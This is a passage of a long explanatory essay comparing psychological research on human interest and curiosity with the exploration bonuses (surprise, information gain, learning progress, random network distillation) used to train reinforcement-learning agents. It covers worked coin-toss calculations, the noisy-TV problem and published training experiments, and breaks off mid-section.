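An agent can fill interest's role in memory through attention, without a special memory system. Its bonus must make it process some experiences more thoroughly, and its ordinary learning must retain more of what it processes thoroughly. Visiting interesting places more often would not be enough, because people remembered interesting answers better even when they had seen every answer only once. If interest also strengthens storage directly, a closer match would require the bonus to change how firmly the agent stores an experience, for example by making the agent replay it more often. The evidence from people supports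 the need for more thorough processing much more strongly than the need for a direct effect on storage.

Human memory depends on how interesting an answer turns out to be, so a bonus that the agent computes after an observation at least comes at the right time. But a bonus that measures only surprise looks like a poor substitute for interest. Sobczak and colleagues asked people how surprising they found each answer, and found moderate evidence that surprise had no overall effect on recall. In young adults, surprise improved recall when they had not been curious and worsened it when they had.

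## Studies of what causes interest and when it fades

Surprise may help make things interesting even if it doesn't improve memory overall. Most later researchers build on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who began in the 1950s by trying to explain why laboratory animals explore. Schmidt and Rotgans (2020) write in *Epistemic Curiosity and Situational Interest* that Berlyne first thought of curiosity as a biological drive, like hunger, that a situation arouses and information satisfies, and later as a need to reduce uncertainty.

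### Novelty, complexity and understanding

Berlyne thought that people explore things that are new, complex or at odds with their expectations. He called these properties collative variables because people can only notice them by comparing (collating) a thing with other things or with what they expected. According to Turner (2006), in *Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest*, Berlyne found that people also looked longer at things they rated as more interesting.

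In 2005, Paul Silvia proposed that interest depends on two appraisals, which are evaluations of a situation that give rise to an emotion. People must judge that something is new or complex, and that they are able to understand it. Silvia calls the second appraisal coping potential. On this account, something new that people feel unable to understand confuses them instead. This would explain why a page of advanced algebra doesn't interest most people, even though it is new and complex to them.

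Turner, whose thesis Silvia supervised, describes five of Silvia's tests of this model. In one, people chose the most interesting of several random polygons with 4 to 160 sides. Those who thought themselves good at understanding complex art chose more complex polygons. When people instead chose the most enjoyable polygon, complexity did not predict their choice. In another test, readers given information about the meaning of an obscure postmodern poem found it more interesting than readers given no help. Because Silvia decided who got the help, this is the best evidence in the series that being able to understand something causes interest.

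Silvia also showed people simple and complex works of experimental art. Ability to understand strongly predicted interest in the complex works but not in the simple ones, where there was little to understand. Another test compared each person's ratings of more than 30 abstract pictures only with that person's other ratings. Otherwise, easily interested people might also think they understand everything, which would produce a correlation between people even if the appraisals had no effect. Both appraisals still predicted interest in this test.

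Novelty, complexity and the ability to understand something don't affect everyone's interest equally. In *Are the sources of interest the same for everyone?*, Silvia, Henson and Templin (2009) found two groups among people who rated abstract art. In the larger group (68%), novelty and complexity had the stronger effect on interest, while in the smaller group (32%), ability to understand did.

### Pleasantness and importance

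In an older model, pleasantness was central to interest. In 1985, Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall times they had felt each of 15 emotions, and they remembered interest as pleasant. But people often call something interesting when they mean they liked it, so Turner asked students to rate paintings while looking at them or just afterwards.

In Turner's first experiment, 77 students rated 13 paintings on seven-point scales. Some paintings were calming, such as Monet's water lilies, and others disturbing, such as Goya's Saturn devouring his children. Each extra point of novelty and complexity was associated with 0.40 more interest, and each extra point of ease of understanding with 0.21 more. Enjoyment fell by 0.56 with each extra point of novelty and complexity, and was not significantly related to interest.

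Turner's analysis adds the effects of the two appraisals, so more novelty can make up for a painting being harder to understand. By these figures, a painting three points more novel than another and six points harder to understand would be about as interesting (3 × 0.40 − 6 × 0.21 ≈ −0.06). If people have to feel able to understand a thing before it can interest them, novelty shouldn't make up for difficulty. Silvia's comparison of simple and complex art is therefore a better test of how the two appraisals combine.

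The second experiment, with 83 students and 20 paintings, complicates the result for pleasantness, because each extra point of enjoyment was now associated with 0.49 more interest on a nine-point scale. Turner reports that disturbing paintings were again more interesting, but this analysis adjusts for enjoyment, and disturbing paintings were much less enjoyable. Without the adjustment, a painting one point more interesting would be only about 0.1 points more disturbing (0.575 − 0.963 × 0.49 ≈ 0.10), if ratings of interest and enjoyment varied by similar amounts.

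The experiments' results may differ partly because the enjoyment score in the first one included how cheerful or sad each painting was. Together, the experiments suggest that people can be interested in unpleasant things, but not that unpleasantness generally makes things much more interesting.

Turner also timed how long students in the second experiment looked at each painting, without telling them. Each extra point of interest was associated with about 0.8 seconds more looking, while enjoyment made no significant difference. These times are somewhat better evidence than the virtual rooms that interest directs attention, though students still gave their ratings after looking.

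Ellsworth and Smith also suggested that interest is a response to situations that seem important. Importance may well increase interest, but it can hardly be a requirement, since students can find a 160-sided polygon interesting even though it has no bearing on their lives.

Art is an unusual test case because people expect it to be strange, but Silvia points to a similar pair of causes in educational research on texts, in a passage quoted by the blog post *what makes something interesting* (2010). The first is novelty and complexity, and the second is coherence, concreteness and ease of processing. The list may be incomplete, as *Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches* notes that newer evidence points to further appraisals.

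### Expected effort

Whether people can understand an answer is different from how easily they can get it. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, told 82 students that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer to each trivia question. Pressing it 60 times took about 11.5 seconds, and pressing it 15 times took about 3.4. On a seven-point scale, curiosity averaged 3.56 for answers that required 60 presses and 3.53 for those that required 15.

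The students may not have minded eight seconds of key-pressing, so Liquin ran a second experiment in which 86 people could skip the rest of the work after revealing the first letter of each answer. They continued for 4.9 out of 10 easy answers but only 4.1 out of 10 laborious ones, so they did mind the effort. They also continued in 83% of trials where they gave the highest curiosity rating, compared with 5% where they gave the lowest. Yet their average curiosity was almost the same for easy and laborious answers (3.49 and 3.43).

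A third experiment added the risk of failure. Students had to solve a word-search puzzle within nine seconds to see an answer. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they attempted and 42% of the hard ones. Among students who had to attempt every puzzle, curiosity averaged 4.18 before easy puzzles and 4.17 before hard ones.

Liquin's Bayesian analyses favoured no effect of effort by at least 29 to 1 in each experiment. Such ratios depend on how large an effect one expected beforehand, so the confidence intervals are more informative. In the main analyses, the intervals exclude changes in curiosity of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. The only hint of an effect was that people in the second experiment who had to reveal every answer were slightly more curious when less work remained. This difference disappeared when Liquin excluded questions whose answers they were sure they knew.

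Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity depends on what people would learn from the answer, regardless of how hard it is to get. In the experiments on waiting and pain, a person's choice reflects both curiosity and the wait or pain required to satisfy it. An agent would match this pattern if its bonus didn't depend on the effort an action takes but its policy did.

However, people learn nothing about the answer by pressing a key. Effort may well reduce curiosity when it signals that learning will be slow, as in a difficult chemistry course. Liquin also measured curiosity, not interest, so we don't know whether interest is equally insensitive to effort.

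### Interest in a solved problem

Educational psychologists call momentary interest "situational interest". Schmidt and Rotgans argue that, like curiosity, it rises when people notice they can't explain something and falls once they can.

In *Situational interest and learning* (2014), Rotgans and Schmidt asked 32 secondary-school students why the Japanese were able to conquer Singapore in the Second World War. The problem increased interest only in students who lacked the relevant knowledge. In another study, with 60 students, a problem about an eroding island increased interest in those who realised that they didn't know enough to understand it. The researchers also followed 86 students through a three-hour lesson, and interest fell as the students learned more about the problem. But their interest could also have fallen because they got tired.

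Schmidt and Rotgans's 2020 experiment deals with this by changing when students read the explanation. They gave 148 boys at an Australian school the puzzle of why warm water can freeze faster than cold water. Half the boys read an explanation based on evaporation after trying to solve the puzzle, and the other half read it beforehand. To keep the amount of reading equal, each group also read a text about heat that did not help with the puzzle. These were their average interest ratings on a five-point scale:

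| When they read the explanation | At the start | After the first text | After the puzzle | After the second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the puzzle | 2.99 | 3.01 | 3.18 | 2.98 |
| Before the puzzle | 3.02 | 2.98 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

Curiosity followed nearly the same pattern. In the group that read the explanation afterwards, interest rose by 0.17 points with the puzzle (p = 0.023) and fell by 0.20 with the explanation (p = 0.045). Each change is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The other group showed no significant changes, but these results don't establish that the groups differed, because the test comparing their changes in ratings was far from significant (p = 0.79).

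One reason may be that few of the boys who read the explanation first absorbed it. When they then tried to explain the puzzle, they mentioned evaporation an average of 0.34 times, compared with 0.15 times for boys who had not yet read about it. The experiment fits the idea that interest fades as a gap in knowledge closes, but is only weak evidence for it.

Classroom studies have also found that interest can rise or fall. Holstermann and colleagues found in 2012 that interest rose during a lesson in which students dissected frogs, while Randler and Bogner found in 2007 that it fell over a unit about ecosystems. A dissection keeps revealing new things, so these results need not conflict, but they show that interest doesn't fall simply because a lesson goes on.

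Repetition should reduce interest when it leaves nothing more to learn. In the infants' task with four places, for example, a shape that always reappears in the same place gives the imagined observer 0.078 bits of information the first time but about 0.001 bits the tenth time.

Boredom doesn't necessarily indicate mastery, though, because a lecture that is too hard to follow can also be boring. Schmidt and Rotgans's interest scale includes the item "Presently I feel bored", so a lower score could reflect either mastery or difficulty. To show that interest fades with mastery, researchers need to measure both learning and interest.

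### Individual interest and knowledge

The main contrary evidence comes from research on individual interest, the last two phases of the model in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006). Schmidt and Rotgans report that Renninger and Hidi later argued that knowledge satisfies curiosity but tends to make interested people seek more knowledge.

The model draws partly on Renninger's work with children aged two to five. In *Exploring interest in education*, a profile of Hidi from OISE, an education institute in Toronto, Hidi recalls that children's individual interests affected what they looked at in kindergarten, what they played with and how they remembered. These observations suggest that individual interest can start early and affect much of what a child does, but they don't show that learning more about a subject strengthens interest in it.

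Rotgans and Schmidt tested this more directly in *The relation between individual interest and knowledge acquisition* (2017). They compared whether individual interest leads to knowledge, knowledge leads to individual interest, or each increases the other. The results supported the second possibility. This agrees with the four-phase model that individual interest grows with knowledge, but it challenges the common belief that individual interest makes people learn.

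Rotgans and Schmidt also tested whether repeated episodes of interest build lasting interest. In *Interest development* (2017), one group of students worked on four science problems designed to arouse interest, while a control group took the same course without them. Only the group with the problems became interested repeatedly, and only that group's individual interest grew as a result. The finding supports a central part of the four-phase model, which they say had little empirical support until then. It also shows that repeating an activity doesn't have to make it boring if each repetition brings a new problem.

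Individual interest seems to matter less once a task is under way. In *How individual interest influences situational interest* (2017), Rotgans and Schmidt measured students' momentary interest seven times during a task. Individual interest significantly influenced it only at the beginning, and only momentary interest predicted what students learned. A student who loves physics may therefore start a lesson more interested than a classmate, but their interest soon depends more on the problem they are working on.

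In addition to knowledge, a newer paper by the same name, *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (2026), stresses the roles of genetics, personal characteristics, other people and the design of the environment in how individual interest develops. These all affect what first triggers a person's interest.

### What fades and what grows

Interest in a problem can fade while individual interest in its subject grows, because solving one problem often raises others. A student who learns that evaporation explains why warm water freezes first has less reason to keep puzzling over that problem. But the student can now ask whether warm water would still freeze first in a covered cup, a question that would hardly have seemed worth asking before.

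Silvia's two appraisals help explain this. Learning about a problem makes it less novel, which reduces interest in it, but also makes harder problems easier to understand. If Turner's figures for paintings applied to physics problems, a solved problem that had become three points less novel and two points easier to understand would lose about 0.8 points of interest (−3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.21 ≈ −0.8). A harder problem that was as novel as before but two points easier to understand would gain about 0.4 points.

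Schmidt and Rotgans reply similarly to Renninger and Hidi, arguing that the interest that grows with knowledge is individual interest. Some disagreement remains about the second of the four phases. Rotgans and Schmidt doubt that momentary interest is ever maintained, and suggest that new problems arouse it again each time. Researchers could test this by asking students how interested they are just after they solve each problem and again when they meet the next one. They could also count the new questions students ask, to see whether those questions make individual interest grow.

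The fifth role therefore has two parts. Interest in a particular thing fades as a person runs out of things to learn from it, while individual interest in the subject can survive or grow, because what the person has learned brings new questions within reach. An agent fills the first part if mastering a thing causes both its bonus for that thing and its exploration of it to decline. A bonus that shrinks with every visit does not fill this part, because it shrinks whether or not the agent learns anything. To fill the second part as well, an agent that masters one thing would have to become more inclined to seek out related things it has not yet mastered.

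## What follows mathematically from each kind of bonus

Whether mastering a thing reduces an agent's bonus for it depends on how the designers calculate the bonus. Three coins are enough to show the differences. Suppose that an agent can toss any of them as often as it likes, and that tossing earns no task reward:

- The fair coin lands heads half the time, and the agent knows this.
- The biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the agent starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely.
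- The two-headed coin always lands heads, and the agent knows this too.

### Surprise

A surprise bonus for an observation o is

surprise = −log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the agent gave to o beforehand. Kidd and colleagues measured the surprise of their infants' boxes in the same way. Every toss of the fair coin is worth 1 bit, however often the agent tosses it, and every toss of the two-headed coin is worth 0.

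The biased coin is in between. The agent predicts it with the rule that the imagined observer of those boxes used, (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k heads in n tosses, which statisticians call Laplace's rule. That is 1/2 before the first toss, so the first toss is worth 1 bit. After thousands of tosses the probability is close to 0.9, and heads is worth 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits. The average is then

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits

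and it never falls any further. By this time the agent knows all there is to know about the coin, but it still earns nearly half of the original bonus on every toss.

Many agents predict numbers or images instead of assigning probabilities, and their designers use the squared prediction error as the bonus, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module that Kayal and colleagues tested. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the squared error follows the same pattern as before. It averages 0.25 forever on the fair coin, falls from 0.25 to 0.09 on the biased coin, and is 0 on the two-headed coin.

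### Information gain

An information-gain bonus compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

information gain = Σ new(h) × log₂[new(h)/old(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis about how the world works, old(h) and new(h) are its probabilities before and after the observation, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, Itti and Baldi proposed it as a better measure of surprise, which they called Bayesian surprise. They named its unit the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of a hypothesis's probability.

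The agent has only one hypothesis about the fair coin and one about the two-headed coin, so no toss can change its beliefs and the information gain is always 0. About the biased coin it has infinitely many hypotheses, one for each bias θ between 0 and 1, so an integral replaces the sum. If the first toss lands heads, each bias becomes 2θ times as plausible as it was. A bias of 0.9 becomes 1.8 times as plausible, for example, and a bias of 0.1 only 0.2 times. The gain is

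∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.279 bits

and tails would give the same. After nine heads in ten tosses, another head gives only 0.012 bits, while a tail still gives 0.272. Both approach 0 as the tosses accumulate. (These figures are not comparable with those from the infants' task, where the calculation was about predictions of the next event and not beliefs about a hidden cause. By that measure, the first toss would give 0.082 bits.)

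*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the surprise of any observation into the information gain and a remainder, which is how surprising the observation still is, on average, under the agent's new beliefs. For the first toss of the biased coin the split is 1 = 0.279 + 0.721, and for any toss of the fair coin it is 1 = 0 + 1. A surprise bonus counts the remainder as well as the information gain, so it rewards the agent even for observations that teach it nothing.

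An agent can calculate its information gain only after it has seen the observation, which is too late to help it decide what to do. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the expected gain: the surprise the agent expects, minus the surprise it would expect on average if it knew which hypothesis was true. An agent can approximate this by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. If every model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, the models don't disagree, even though the outcome is random.

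The same paper's proof that this bonus fades assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth and that some technical conditions hold. The speed depends on the world. For one kind of model, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions that describe states and actions, and α measures how smoothly outcomes depend on them. If α is 2 and d is also 2, the agent needs 8 times as much data to halve its bonus. If d is 10, it needs 128 times as much. Agents that choose their observations well may do better than this, but a bonus that fades in theory could still outlast a realistic training run.

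### Learning progress

Computer scientists arrived at the learning-progress bonus after trying surprise. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls that early agents in 1990 earned rewards in proportion to their prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its errors are large. Random events break this assumption, so in 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement itself:

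learning progress = error of the old model − error of the new model

Schmidhuber tests both models on everything the agent has observed so far. After one toss of the biased coin, the only data are that toss, and the new model gives the result a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The surprise therefore falls by log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. This test makes the new model look better than it is, because the model has just learned from the toss used to test it. In Schmidhuber's most general version, the error is the length of a program that reproduces the data, so a model that only memorises the data gains nothing.

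The next toss of the coin is a fairer test. If the first toss landed heads, the surprise of the next one averages 0.685 bits, and if it landed tails, 1.485 bits. Since heads is nine times as likely, the overall average is

0.9 × 0.685 + 0.1 × 1.485 ≈ 0.765 bits

and the expected learning progress is 1 − 0.765 = 0.235 bits. Like information gain, it tends to 0 as the tosses accumulate. On the fair and two-headed coins the model never changes, so there is never any progress.

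Unlike information gain, learning progress can be negative. If the first toss of the biased coin lands tails, the agent still gains 0.279 bits of information, but its predictions get worse by 0.485 bits.

Comparing errors on different data can make an agent appear to have learned something when it hasn't. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* describes a robot that has been trying to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its errors drop at once. Similarly, an agent that switched from the fair coin to the two-headed one would appear to make a full bit of progress, over four times what it expects from the first toss of the biased coin.

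*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) avoids this by dividing a robot's situations into regions and measuring progress within each one. With typical settings, the robot averages its error over roughly the last 25 predictions in a region and compares it with the same average 15 predictions earlier. Averaging reduces the influence of chance but adds a delay. If the robot suddenly mastered a region, its bonus there would take about 40 more predictions to disappear.

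The table gives the average bonus per toss, in bits. Learning progress is measured on the next toss.

| Coin | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased, first toss | 1 | 0.279 | 0.235 |
| Biased, after nine heads in ten tosses | 0.495 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Biased, in the long run | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The noisy-TV problem

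An agent that maximises surprise will toss the fair coin forever, because the biased coin is equally surprising only on the first toss. An agent that maximises information gain or learning progress starts with the biased coin. Eventually it has almost nothing left to learn from any of the coins, and the task reward then determines what it does.

If a television showing static has 10,000 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, every frame carries 10,000 bits of surprise, more than almost anything else the agent could look at. But an agent that knows the pixels are random learns nothing from them. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes a similar example by Itti and Baldi, the snow-screen paradox. The first frame of static may well change a viewer's beliefs, since it suggests that the set has lost its signal. Each later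 frame is just as improbable, but the viewer learns nothing new from it.

Events don't have to be truly random to cause this problem. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that runs fast into a wall and bounces off unpredictably. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot can't measure its own body and the wall precisely enough to apply them. If it were rewarded for prediction errors, it might keep running into the wall. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π. An agent that only tracks how often each digit occurs will get about 3.3 bits of surprise from every digit, although a short program can calculate them all.

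A surprise bonus draws agents towards whatever they fail to predict, whether or not they could ever learn to, while a learning-progress bonus draws them only towards what they are getting better at. In this respect learning progress is closer to human interest, which according to Silvia requires both novelty and a sense that one can understand the thing. The match isn't exact, because people can judge that they can understand something before they have made any progress with it.

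One might try to fix the surprise bonus by making it largest for moderate surprise, which is where the infants in the experiments by Kidd and colleagues were least likely to look away. Oudeyer and Kaplan write such a bonus as

bonus = C₁ × exp(−C₂ × (error − target)²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. They object that an engineer has to guess the target, and that the right target may differ from one situation to another. The biased coin shows a further problem. If the target happened to be 0.469 bits, the bonus would be largest once the agent had fully mastered the coin, and the agent would go on tossing it for ever.

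The formulas imply this only for an agent that follows its bonus perfectly. Training experiments, including some with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, test what agents actually do. How people respond to noise is a separate question.

### The alarm machine

An agent that ignores noise may still learn less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether an agent that maximised its bonus perfectly would also choose the most informative experience available. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

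When the machine starts, the agent must make a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display on but reveals nothing about the alarm in advance. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, the agent can observe the alarm if it rings.

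Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by asking whether the record of one experience could replace the record of the other. By this test, inspection is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it could make up a realistic display record. An agent that played could not work out what inspection would have shown, since even after a very long silence the alarm might be about to ring.

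An agent that maximises surprise always chooses play mode, however much it discounts later rewards. The first observation yields 2 bits of surprise on average in either mode. After that, the display's random colour in play mode yields another bit at every second step, while the blank display in inspection mode yields none.

A count bonus can also lead an agent to prefer a random display to real information, even though the bonus shrinks with every repetition. In the version Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation the agent has already seen N times earns 1/√(N + 1). In inspection mode almost every observation is the same, so the bonus soon dwindles. In play mode the agent also sees other symbols, which have their own counts. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most about 16.6, while one that keeps pressing the same play button earns at least 19.5.

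Rewards for changes in belief do better. Viteri and colleagues analyse four of them, and all four lead a discounting agent to inspect. But two of them fail in another example, where the world contains four hidden bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can either learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting:

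| Measure of the change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

A reward for the total absolute change in an agent's probabilities can be greater for several small updates than for one large update that teaches the same things. Suppose the agent starts with 16 possibilities, each with a probability of 1/16. Learning the answer at once raises the true possibility by 15/16 and lowers the others by a total of 15/16, for a reward of 1.875. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities and earns a reward of 1, so learning the answer in four one-bit steps earns 4. No single update can earn more than 2. Information gain has no such limit,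 and the expected gains from successive steps add up to the expected gain from learning the same things at once.

This is a fault in a reward for gathering information, but it may not be one in a model of interest. Many readers would rather get the clues in a murder mystery one at a time than read a plot summary, and some would rather read a good novel with an unresolved ending.

Viteri and colleagues prove that any strict improvement in the evidence an agent collects increases its total information gain, as long as the agent doesn't discount later gains. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. They extend it to some infinite sets of worlds, but not to the alarm example, in which the alarm could ring at any of infinitely many times. Given unlimited time, every policy in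 that example gains the same total of 2 bits, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to inspect.

Discounting solves the problem with the alarm, because inspection provides information sooner. But it can also make an agent choose less information over more. If an agent halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, it will prefer one bit now to two bits two steps later, which are worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

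Learning progress has a different weakness. In another example, one button reveals a hidden fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and another gives the result of a coin toss, which then repeats for ever. A learner that doesn't know which button is which can't tell the two kinds of record apart, and it earns the same progress by compressing either. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for at least one arrangement of the buttons, pressing the coin-toss button is among the best policies. This need not be true if the learner knows the arrangement.

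### Consequences for the five roles

Any of these bonuses can make an agent approach things, because training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, which includes the bonus. Suppose that each toss of the biased coin reduces task reward by 0.2, and that β, the weight of the bonus, is 1. An agent with an information-gain bonus will toss the coin once, for a bonus of 0.279, but not a second time, because the bonus would be only 0.197. An agent with a surprise bonus will keep giving up task reward to toss the fair coin forever.

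None of the three formulas includes a term for the effort an action takes, so effort affects the agent's choice but not its bonus. This matches Liquin's findings about effort and curiosity in people.

A bonus can also make an agent persist at an otherwise unrewarded activity for as long as the bonus lasts. Someone stuck on a problem for an hour may have made no measurable progress, so a learning-progress bonus would be zero, and an agent would stay only if it expected progress later. Schmidhuber's theory allows for this, because the agent maximises all the progress it expects in the future. Oudeyer and colleagues simplified their robots by having them maximise only the progress expected at the next step, so such a robot has no reason to continue through a period without progress. An agent with a surprise bonus has the opposite problem, because it will persist at something it can't predict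 even when it can't learn to predict it.

Information gain and learning progress fade as the agent masters something. Surprise fades completely only if the thing is then fully predictable. A count bonus that depends on the number of tosses fades at the same rate on all three coins.

Behaviour may fade more slowly than the bonus. Schmidhuber warns that traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to produce optimal behaviour when rewards decline as the agent revisits things. For example, if an algorithm moves its value estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, and the bonus drops to zero, the estimate takes about seven more visits to halve.

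The other part of this role is that mastering one thing can lead people to related things. Learning progress could produce this in an agent. Schmidhuber notes that people who have studied the principles of twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schoenberg more than people who haven't, presumably because they can find patterns that others miss. Similarly, an agent that has mastered simple patterns may start to make progress on harder ones, which raises its bonus for them. In an ideal learner, however, mastering one thing tends to reduce the information gain from related things. If several biased coins come from the same mint, the agent learns something about the others by studying one, so on average it has less to learn from them.

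None of the formulas contains a term for perceptual attention. Each assigns a number to a given observation. Doubling β won't make an agent process the image in front of it more thoroughly or ignore the background. A bonus can direct attention if looking is one of the agent's actions, as when a robot turns its camera, but attention is then a form of approach.

*Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction* describes how Itti and Baldi, in their work on human vision, calculate Bayesian surprise separately for each small patch of an image and combine the results into a "saliency map". The map predicts quite well where people look, but only if we also assume that the eyes go to the patches with the highest values.

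Some agents with exploration bonuses do filter what they perceive. Kayal and colleagues explain that one network in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns to represent the features of the environment that the agent's actions control and to ignore the rest. But this network is trained to predict which action the agent took, not to increase the bonus, so given the same experiences, it would learn the same filter with β set to 0.

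The formulas don't contain a term for the strength of memory either. An information-gain bonus is large when an observation changes the agent's beliefs a lot, but it measures that change rather than causing it. After each toss of the biased coin, the agent adds one to its count of heads or tails, and it would do the same without a bonus. In Schmidhuber's framework, the agent stores its entire history, including the dull parts, so it can't retain interesting experiences more completely than boring ones.

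A bonus can still improve memory indirectly, by making the agent return to some things more often. To improve its memory for things it has seen only once, designers would have to connect the bonus to how the agent stores or replays experiences, and none of these formulas does that.

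## Training experiments with agents that receive bonuses

A few designers have linked measures of surprise to how an agent replays its experiences. Others have built agents that steer their own gaze or return to places they left half explored. In each case, either the bonus or an added part could explain the agent's behaviour. In several experiments in 2017 and 2018, researchers isolated the effect of the bonus by training the same agent with and without it. Newer methods have since scored higher, but these experiments still show clearly how a bonus changes behaviour.

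### Approach

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which gives an agent a bonus for prediction errors. With no other reward, an agent in the 3D shooting game VizDoom learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. In Super Mario Bros., what an agent learned by exploring the first level helped it explore later levels faster.

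In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with similar bonuses and no task rewards in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents that used the module's learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In a two-player version of Pong where bonuses drove both players, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

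The high scores were a side effect of seeking bonuses. In Breakout, for example, a ball knocks out bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as more of them disappear. Losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, which earns little bonus, so agents learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that bonuses often lead to high scores because game designers put new things along the path to success. But in some games, such as Ice Hockey, agents did worse than random play.

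The clearest evidence that the bonus itself causes approach comes from a maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was for reaching the farthest room. Agents that received only this reward never got there. Agents that also received the bonus usually learned to get there every time, so they fill this part of interest's role through their policies.

Bonuses don't always help. Kayal and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Atari games suggesting that bonuses such as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's did no better than occasionally acting at random. In their own experiments in small grid worlds, a bonus for rarely visited states led to the best exploration when the agent received a simple code for each square. It did much worse when the agent received images, because almost every image is new and the agent must first learn which ones to treat as the same.

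### Noise and familiarity

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to avoid the noisy-TV problem with a bonus based on two neural networks. One has fixed random settings and turns each image from the game into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar images and improve as the agent sees similar ones, so its error can serve as a bonus for novelty. A given image always produces the same numbers, so chance plays no part in what the second network has to predict.

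Agents with this bonus scored an average of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents without a bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human player scored 4,753. Agents with a bonus for errors in predicting the next image scored only 400 and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. In this version of the game, the agent's last action sometimes repeats at random, so an agent near a doorway can't tell which room it will be in a moment later. Each crossing therefore stayed hard to predict and kept earning the bonus, however often the agent made it.

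The same thing happened when Burda and colleagues added a television to their nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module gave little protection because its features represent whatever the agent controls, which here included the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposed estimating how noisy each event is and subtracting the estimate from the bonus.

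The bonus also faded in the random-network experiments. Agents that received only the bonus found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and in one run the agent found 21. Their game scores rose as they picked up keys and opened doors, then became erratic because interacting with the same objects again no longer earned much bonus. Both the bonus and the behaviour declined without any rule that made the agent stop.

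However, the bonus faded as things became familiar, whether or not the agent had mastered them. Learning to predict a random network's output doesn't teach an agent how keys or skulls work. An agent that had seen a locked door a thousand times would lose its bonus for the door even if it had never learned to open it. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, similarly object that bonuses for rarely visited states risk making an agent move on before it has properly learned. They combined such a bonus with one for prediction error. The combination explored more efficiently than either the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or random networks in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm, but was not consistently better in a simpler task with a car on a hill.

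Familiarity doesn't always stop the behaviour. Once the random-network agents had collected the game rewards they knew how to get, they often spent their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for them.

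### Learning Progress Monitoring

A bonus for learning progress should fade with mastery and ignore noise. The hard part is measuring progress when every observation is a large image. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which also uses two networks:

- The world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action.
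- The error model predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update.

The agent then receives

bonus = predicted old log error − actual new log error

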